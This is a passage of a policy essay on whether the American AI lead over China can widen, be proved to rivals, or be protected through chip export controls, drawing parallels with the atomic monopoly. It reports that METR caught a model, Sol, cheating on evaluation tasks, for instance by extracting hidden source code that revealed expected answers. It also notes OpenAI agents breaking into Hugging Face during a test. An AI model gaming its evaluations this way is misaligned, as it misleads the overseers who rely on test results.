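Many things could keep the lead from widening by itself, including a shortage of chips. Researchers, human or artificial, need chips to run the experiments that show which of their ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would wait a long time to run their experiments.

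Whether the queue stops the acceleration depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how companies responded to changing prices, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may teach researchers little about what works at the largest scale, although extrapolating from very small models already has some success.

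Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which *T* is the computing power available for training:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose *T* is fixed at 10. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. The paper adds that researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because their supply of chips kept growing. If so, past progress is a poor guide to what they would find if that supply stopped growing.

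A third obstacle is that AI may help with only some of the research. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes something like this already happening at Anthropic, whose model Claude produces code so quickly that the people reviewing it have become the bottleneck.

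Time is also a limit. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, and three months is nearly half of a 6.5-month lead.

If chips turn out to be the binding limit, the lead will depend on who has more of them. It could still widen, since American companies have far more than Chinese ones, but this would be because of purchases and export rules, which governments can influence, and much less because of AI systems improving each other.

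### Evidence from the companies

Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026, and Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how fast the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while everything else stayed the same, the research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps people with the other 74%, so the actual speedup could be larger.

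According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes its internal research as significantly faster thanks to AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Other figures from the company are larger. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card, which Anthropic published with the model, thought AI made them about four times as productive. Code output could grow eightfold while research speed less than doubles if most of the extra code doesn't matter much or waits for review.

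AI models have had mixed results on tests of research skill. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. The models could spend up to $10,000 but have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with the apple harvest but reach only the low branches. On that view, impressive early gains are weak evidence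 that AI can make the harder improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a verdict. While people still do part of the research, self-sustaining acceleration requires three numbers to multiply to more than one:

- the return to research effort, *r*, which they take to be about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year;
- the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency;
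- the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point on the index, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7 on the index, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. The paper's estimate of the real figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was hard to distinguish from zero. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above that model, so a fourfold productivity gain between the two would be about 9% a point. The paper describes fourfold as very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be a little over 4% a point.

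So the loop seems too weak at present, but the result depends heavily on *r*, and other estimates of it are higher. The same formula gives these thresholds:

| Estimate of *r* | Basis | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Efficiency triples each year | 15% |
| 1.2 | Ho and Whitfill, lowest subfield | 13% |
| 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill, highest subfield | 8% |
| 2.1 | Efficiency grows tenfold each year | 7% |

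The tenfold figure is Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole training process. In the bottom two rows, 9% is enough and the acceleration has already begun. I give these rows little weight, because they combine the highest estimates of *r* with a productivity gain that is probably too high, and 4% would fall short in every row. The tenfold figure may also need to be paired with faster growth in research effort, which would lower *r* again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

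The gain per point is also probably rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues read the same calculation as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some participants expected rapid acceleration, while others saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, in which the academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the staff of AI companies.

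### Whether a widening lead helps

In the example above, the rival reaches 16-hour tasks in 6.5 months however fast the leader moves. If 16-hour systems are the dangerous ones, a widening lead gives the leader better tools but no extra time to prepare. At that point, the leader has systems that can do 152-hour tasks if its progress has sped up, and 49-hour tasks if it hasn't.

Better AI helps the leader a lot in some fields and little in others. In cyber security, as Chan and colleagues point out, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, so a leader with much stronger systems could repair a great deal of software in six months. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. The leader therefore needs months to protect people, and a higher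 ratio of its capabilities to its rivals' doesn't provide that time.

The lead does grow in months if the rival can't speed up. In the example it reaches 13 months, slightly longer than the time between Stalin's agreement to an atomic energy commission and the commission's vote. But negotiators wouldn't speed up either. If progress were ten times as fast, a year of talks would span ten years of progress at today's pace, and the agreement would describe systems that nobody used any more. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their measures in advance.

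A widening lead's effect on the rival may matter more than its effect on timing. In 1946 the Soviet Union could turn down the American plan and lose little by waiting, because its target was fixed and it was getting closer to its own bomb. A country that faces a widening lead loses ground by waiting, so it might accept terms now that it would refuse if it expected to catch up. It might also try to stop the leader while it still can, through sabotage or the threat of it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the 22-author paper, warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

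The leader also has an incentive to stall, because if its ratio is 3 today and it expects 9.5 next year, it will get better terms by waiting. The rival can see this, and has reason to doubt that a much stronger leader would keep a promise it made when the two were closer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described in his newsletter a framework in which strategy depends on, among other things, whether one actor can build a decisive lead and whether people can cooperate to restrain AI. These questions are hard to separate, since a government that believes a decisive lead is possible has less reason to try restraint.

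If an AI lead accelerates itself, however, the leader could offer to limit its own speed, for instance by restricting how much AI research it hands over to AI. The United States had nothing like this to trade in 1946. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under such a limit but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese companies would have less American progress to follow. The more strongly the lead accelerates itself, the more the limit would be worth to a rival and the more the leader would give up. Both sides would also need a way to verify the limit, and IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a consortium of government and industry to develop the technology.

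On present evidence, a government shouldn't count on the lead widening. The best available estimate puts the loop below its threshold, but the true value could be much higher or lower. This may be a good moment to bargain, because the leader can't be sure that waiting will pay off and the rival can't be sure that it will ever catch up. But the leader's government will probably get much of its advice from AI companies, whose staff are more inclined to expect explosive growth. They also have the best data, so they may be right. In the 1940s, though, the people with the most access to secrets most overestimated how long the American monopoly would last.

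The rival will know even less. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies to keep their strongest research systems for internal use. Outsiders could then judge the leader's speed only from the products it chose to release, months later, and a nervous government would have to base its response on a guess.

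## Proving the lead to rivals and to one's own side

A leader that wants to bargain with its advantage has to convince others that the advantage exists. The United States did this on 6 August 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima with a single bomb. The attack proved the capability without revealing how many more bombs the country had, which hardly anyone knew.

Nobody has staged a comparable proof of an AI lead. The nearest thing was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

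### The tests at Bikini

The United States demonstrated the bomb again less than three weeks after Baruch presented his plan. In July 1946 it exploded two atomic bombs among more than 90 target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, after moving the 167 inhabitants to another island. The tests grew out of a quarrel between the army's air force, whose leaders thought the bomb had made navies obsolete, and the navy, which wanted to find out what its ships could survive. The National Security Archive (2016) reports that the first test was due on 15 May but Truman postponed it because of the United Nations talks.

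Some people in Washington thought the tests would help those talks. James Conant, who had recommended international inspections in 1944, argued that the Russians were more likely to accept control "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs". The government invited two observers from each country on the United Nations commission. Nuremberg Media's *Operation Crossroads Launched at Bikini Atoll* (2021) names the Soviet observers as Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who ran a cyclotron laboratory, and Simon Peter Alexandrov. Alexandrov was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project.

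The first bomb missed its target by several thousand feet and sank five ships. Reporters watching from 20 miles away treated it as a dud, though newspapers soon explained that the bomb would have killed the ships' crews. The second, which went off underwater, sank nine ships and left others so contaminated that an American military board called them "radioactive stoves". The State Department sent a film to Moscow and to Paris, where diplomats were negotiating the peace. Time reported that the delegates in Paris left the theatre in silence and that the Soviet government made no comment.

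The Bikini tests gave American forces the data they wanted, but any diplomatic gain is hard to find. Alexandrov told an American scientist that the purpose was "to frighten the Soviets", that they were "not afraid", and that Soviet planes could easily bomb American cities. In newspaper reports collected as *Operation Crossroads*, a Soviet commentator named Lemin called the tests "atomic diplomacy" and predicted that they would stimulate an arms race. Around the time of the second explosion, the Soviet Union flatly rejected the Baruch Plan. Makhijani suggests in *The Atom Bomb visits Bikini* that the tests previewed the punishments Baruch had in mind for violators, which is unlikely to have made his plan more attractive.

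Alexandrov would probably have denied being afraid whether or not he was, and historians know little about Stalin's reaction. But the tests were only the fourth and fifth atomic explosions, and Soviet spies had already told Moscow a good deal about the bomb. The tests also used up two bombs when the United States had around ten. The Joint Chiefs of Staff shelved a third test, partly because it would have used another bomb and distracted Los Alamos from designing a lighter weapon.

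Hiroshima had much larger effects. It helped get proposals for international control a serious hearing, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, it also led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own.

### When revealing a capability pays

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) try to explain when states show rivals what they can do and when they hide it. They focus on clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an adversary understands them. For example, an enemy that discovers a way into its computers can repair the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

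Such a capability is hard to turn into political influence. A state can't influence others with a capability it keeps secret, but it may lose the capability by demonstrating it, and it may not be believed if it merely claims to have it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) illustrates the problem with secrecy using the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but doesn't reveal it in time to deter an attack.

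Long explained their answer on a podcast, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). It depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same job, and on how quickly the rival could fix the weakness:

| | Rival could fix the weakness quickly | Rival would need years |
|---|---|---|
| State has no other way to do the job | Hide it | Depends on the case |
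| State has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Show it |

Green and Long's main example is the tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States had no other source of warning of a major war as good as this tracking, and it thought the Soviets could easily respond if they found out, so it kept the tracking secret. A spy ring revealed it, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home. By the 1980s American officials believed the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew how the tracking worked, and American admirals discussed it openly in Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim of this openness was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

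A state can also reveal a capability while concealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed them misleading information about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends showing the ability and hiding the technical data as a general approach.

The theory needs extending to cover AI, because it mainly concerns whether a rival can counter a capability it sees. A rival might also copy the capability, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discussed in an exchange about the article. In 1946 there was no defence against the atomic bomb, so showing it did not weaken it, but the Soviet Union could copy it and later did.

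An AI system that breaks into computers fits the original theory well, since a rival who sees which flaw it used will repair that flaw. But if the system finds new flaws easily, the leader loses little by revealing a few. Demonstrating a general ability, such as writing software or doing research, gives the rival nothing to repair. The leader then has to worry only that the rival will copy the ability or be frightened into a larger effort, as the Soviet Union was after Hiroshima.

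Long adds that a state gains little by revealing a capability in a crisis unless it can lock in the political result, because the rival may give way, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. With an AI lead of about six months, the rival would return much sooner. A leader would therefore do best to have terms ready to sign before it demonstrates the capability.

### Why benchmark scores persuade poorly

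AI companies mostly prove their strength by publishing scores on standard tests, but some of these tests can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games; and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. On these tests, a Chinese model that only matched Astra would look as good as any American successor.

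Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out an unfamiliar game's rules and goal without instructions. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and compress long histories. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% with the second harness, 34 points above its best standard score.

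ARC Prize has sensible reasons to publish both scores. The standard harness compares companies on equal terms, and the other shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. But the higher score spread more widely. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the news site The Next Web, traces how people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol, not thirteen times as the popular comparison implied. The site admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. A foreign government that saw only the headlines would also have overestimated the improvement.

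Cheating causes a third problem. METR (2026) applied its task-length measure to Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
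| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

If task length doubles every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. That is almost three times the estimated American lead, and it comes entirely from a choice about scoring. A rival could relax or panic depending on which figure it picked.

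METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR reports that their review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. Chinese officials have less reason than American readers to accept this arrangement.

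### What a demonstration teaches

After Hiroshima, everyone considering building an atomic bomb knew that one could work. A strong AI result helps rivals in the same way, on a smaller scale, by showing that a level of performance is reachable and worth paying for. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride behind the leader to avoid the wind. These companies can read blog posts about promising techniques and adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved.

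Published accounts of ARC-AGI-3 results could show a rival company's engineers where to look for improvements. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize then described how Astra played, including the shorthand it invented to keep track of the games and the small programs it wrote to solve them. These accounts would probably help rivals only modestly, since knowing about a technique doesn't give them a model that uses it as well.

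If the leader published less, outsiders would have less reason to believe its claims. Nobody could have properly interpreted Astra's 99.9% if ARC Prize had not explained the harness. The details that let sceptics check a claim often also help competitors, so more convincing proof tends to reveal more to them.

### Four ways to prove an AI lead

Publishing benchmark scores is the cheapest way to demonstrate a lead, and a leader's companies already do it. Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. But rivals can publish scores just as easily. *America is still beating China in the AI race*, an article in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, describes Z.ai's claim that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the security test CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the claim, and Mythos was well ahead on other measures,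 but the Chinese government could cite it as confidently as the US government cites American scores.

A government institute such as CAISI could test the models instead. Its staff have no product to sell, and they can write private tasks that companies can't train on. Companies would have to give the institute early access to their models, and the institute would have to publish enough detail to be believed. Beijing would still see it as an American agency with a stake in the result. An institute in a third country might seem more neutral, although Britain, which has one of the strongest, is a close American ally.

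The leader could also invite the rival's officials to a private demonstration and ask them to bring their own problems. Problems that the officials wrote the week before can't have leaked into the training data, and the leader wouldn't have to explain how its model works. The officials might still suspect a trick, such as hidden human help, or be impressed by the wrong things. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, with weapons crowded onto their decks, looked more formidable than better American ships that carried their missiles inside the hull. If the demonstration involved breaking into real systems, it would expose the security flaws it used, which could then be fixed, and it could look like a threat. A private demonstration also wouldn't prove the lead to the leader's allies, who, as Montgomery (2019) points out, are part of the audience for displays of military strength.

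Joint evaluation would persuade the rival most. The two governments would agree in advance on the tasks, the harness and how to treat cheating, then test models from both countries. This would remove many of the disputes about benchmarks, but each side would learn where the other's models fail and how it tests them. The leader would be giving this information to a competitor only about six months behind. The tests might also show both sides that the lead is smaller than the leader thought, which would reduce its bargaining power.

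The United States and China have taken only a small step in this direction. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI safety. President Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Exchanging advice about tests reveals much less than running them together, and it does not convince anyone of who is ahead.

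### Doubts on the leader's own side

A leader that offers to restrain itself must also convince its own politicians that it can do so safely. American officials have made this difficult. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays clips of two cabinet members. Bessent calls the United States an AI superpower and says China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". David Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

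In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued that no measurement would settle the matter, because Washington has never said how large a lead would be enough. Qian thinks the problem is psychological. Tests consistently show Chinese models behind, so people point to other Chinese strengths, which she calls the "but China" bundle. These include inputs such as talent, electricity and data, and outcomes such as sales and how widely people use the models.

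She answers several of these. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She warns that as long as the fear goes unexamined, "get ahead first" will serve as a permanent argument against slowing down.

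Her evidence about what Washington believes comes from conversations on one trip. Some of the worries she dismisses are reasonable. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) quotes a former defence official who thinks a three-month gap could disappear if the other side is better at getting AI into military use, which benchmarks don't measure. But this worry also needs a threshold, or it will justify any amount of racing.

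The atomic monopoly supports Qian on this point, since even a complete monopoly didn't make the Joint Chiefs' board on the Bikini tests comfortable. The board finished its report more than a year after the tests, when no other country had a bomb. The report called for American superiority in atomic weapons, and for Congress to let presidents wage preventive war on countries that were acquiring them.

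Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is "comfortably ahead". That may be right, but Qian wants someone to define "comfortably", and the definition also has to cover how the lead looks from Beijing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

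Better proof of the present lead would do little to change rivals' belief that they can keep up. Soviet planners in the 1980s had reason to think they couldn't build quiet submarines however much they learned about American tracking. Chinese companies, by contrast, have for three years matched American models a few months after their release. Each time they match a model that was supposed to show them how far behind they were, they gain more evidence that they can keep up.

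## Cutting off a rival's inputs: uranium then, chips now

A leader that can't persuade its rival to give up can still slow it down by denying it something it needs. The United States tried this with uranium, starting before it had a bomb, and has tried it with AI chips since 2022. Chip controls have a better chance of working than the uranium monopoly did, but they too act slowly, and an AI leader doesn't have much time.

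### Buying up the uranium

Before the Second World War, industry used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment. Few had prospected for it, and according to Gordin most people thought it was rare. General Groves wanted to control as much of it as possible, to supply his own factories and to keep it from the Soviet Union.

Groves started with a secret survey called the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff read tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights. *Combined Development Trust* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) describes how the Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

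The most important mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. In 1945 the Belgian government gave the Trust exclusive rights to the mine's output. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed that year to keep their uranium and thorium away from the Soviet Union. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, which also works in a bomb.

That December, Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told Secretary of War Robert Patterson how much of the world's uranium the Trust's countries controlled. The answer depended on which uranium he counted:

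| Uranium | Trust's countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already mining it | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon mine at a profit | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade deposits, ten or more years ahead and ignoring cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |

The first figure is the famous one, but it covers only the mines of 1945. The Trust had cornered the market but did not control all the uranium in the ground, and Groves admitted there was "no possibility" of controlling all of the world's supply. He still thought the position was safe, because the Soviet Union probably couldn't use its own low-grade ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", which is what Stalin did.

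### Soviet ore

Stalin knew about part of the scheme, because Donald Maclean, a senior diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent. Soviet geologists searched for uranium across the country and found promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan. The deposits were remote, and building the roads and other works needed to mine them would take years, so most of the first ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 Soviet mines were producing enough for enrichment on an industrial scale, and the first bomb test followed the next year.

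The shortage slowed the Soviet project, but it is unclear by how much. Gordin writes that the Trust's control of uranium "significantly hampered" the Soviets, but he does not say how long the delay was. He also notes that the Americans built their bomb in three and a half years and that no country has done it faster since. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima, when Stalin made the bomb a priority. If the American pace was the fastest possible, all the Soviet obstacles, including the uranium shortage, delayed the bomb by about six months. This estimate is probably too low, since Soviet physicists had American secrets and might have beaten the American time without those obstacles.

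The monopoly also made its owners overconfident. No one on the American side, including Groves, had a good idea of how much uranium the Soviet Union was mining. In 1948, when Soviet ore production was already enough, Groves told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that the country lacked the industry and skill to come close to the Manhattan Project.

### Why chips are harder to replace

Anyone might find uranium by looking for it, but making an advanced AI chip takes a long series of manufacturing steps, several of which only one or a few companies can do.

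- **Lithography machines**, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced ones. According to 80,000 Hours, the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019.
- **The chips themselves.** Nvidia, an American company, took 98% of the revenue from AI chips in 2023, when it shipped 3.76 million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. The best factories are in Taiwan and South Korea.
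- **High-bandwidth memory**, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other so that the processor can read data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market.

A rival that wants to do without these companies has to master their technology itself. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, already has 9.5% of the world market by revenue, but that no Chinese company can produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. CXMT also lacks the most advanced lithography machines.

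American law gives Washington more reach over chips than Groves had over uranium. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made entirely abroad if American technology, software or equipment went into making them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyers' commentary, explains that a 2024 extension covers foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip, and that the government presumes that all foreign chipmaking tools do. Groves had to find each mine and buy or negotiate rights to it, while the Commerce Department can write a rule, though it still needs the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments to cooperate.

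### Four years of chip controls

The controls on AI chips began in earnest in October 2022. American officials had noticed that AI models became more capable when trained with more computing power. If this continued, a country would need advanced chips to build the best AI. The October rule therefore restricted exports to China of AI chips and the tools for making them. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) notes that it also barred Americans, wherever they lived, from supporting Chinese factories that made certain chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports that Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar rules.

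A second rule in October 2023 barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether the rule covered renting out computing time. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in data centres abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

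In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. A few months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and it did not replace it for a year and a half. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this to throwing out a toaster before buying a new one.

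Policy loosened further on 8 December 2025, when the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued for keeping the controls and wrote that the H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there.

On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) took the largest step since 2022 by announcing a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in third countries. Suppliers of such chips now need a licence if they know that the data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100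 chips.

The rule applies worldwide and adds up the power of data centres that share work, so a Chinese company can't split one large training run among several linked sites. It also covers chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were renting them to Chinese companies before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, mostly for companies with American ties.

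The rule's legal basis may be weaker than it looks. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its authority, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user, and it had supported a bill that would have given it this power. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

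### Who has the computing power

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, but estimates of the ratio differ. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to one. Its figure may be higher because it counts computing power by owner instead of location, and American companies also own data centres abroad.

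Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same amount. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand that China's AI industry needs about 2.8 million. The day before, a colleague of its author had arrived at 2.7 million by adding up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the author admits that much of the demand estimate was guesswork.

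Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of the country's total. The range is wide because most smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the median for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips.

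Trade statistics are one way to detect chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, which suggests that enforcement can work when transit countries have a reason to cooperate.

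Renting chips has been a larger channel than smuggling them. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it, without bringing any chips through customs.

Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year. The cards are made for gaming and design and fall just below the limits in the export rules. The companies have shown much less interest in the H200, which they could buy legally. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's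 wish to build up its own chip industry. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The clearest sign that restrictions slow down Chinese AI comes from these two companies. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and that the new limits on renting chips could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rental limits took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain much of the delay so far.

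Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its chips and prefers foreign data centres. It has been releasing a major model about every six months, but according to another anonymous source, it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Kimi K4 would then appear around mid-2027, about six months later than on the usual schedule. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the new rule also applies.

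A six-month delay would nearly double a lead of six or seven months, at least for Moonshot. But these forecasts come from company insiders, who may want sympathy or investors' patience, and the forecasts also depend on how many licences BIS grants. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who expects the effect to vary among companies. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

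### What Huawei can make

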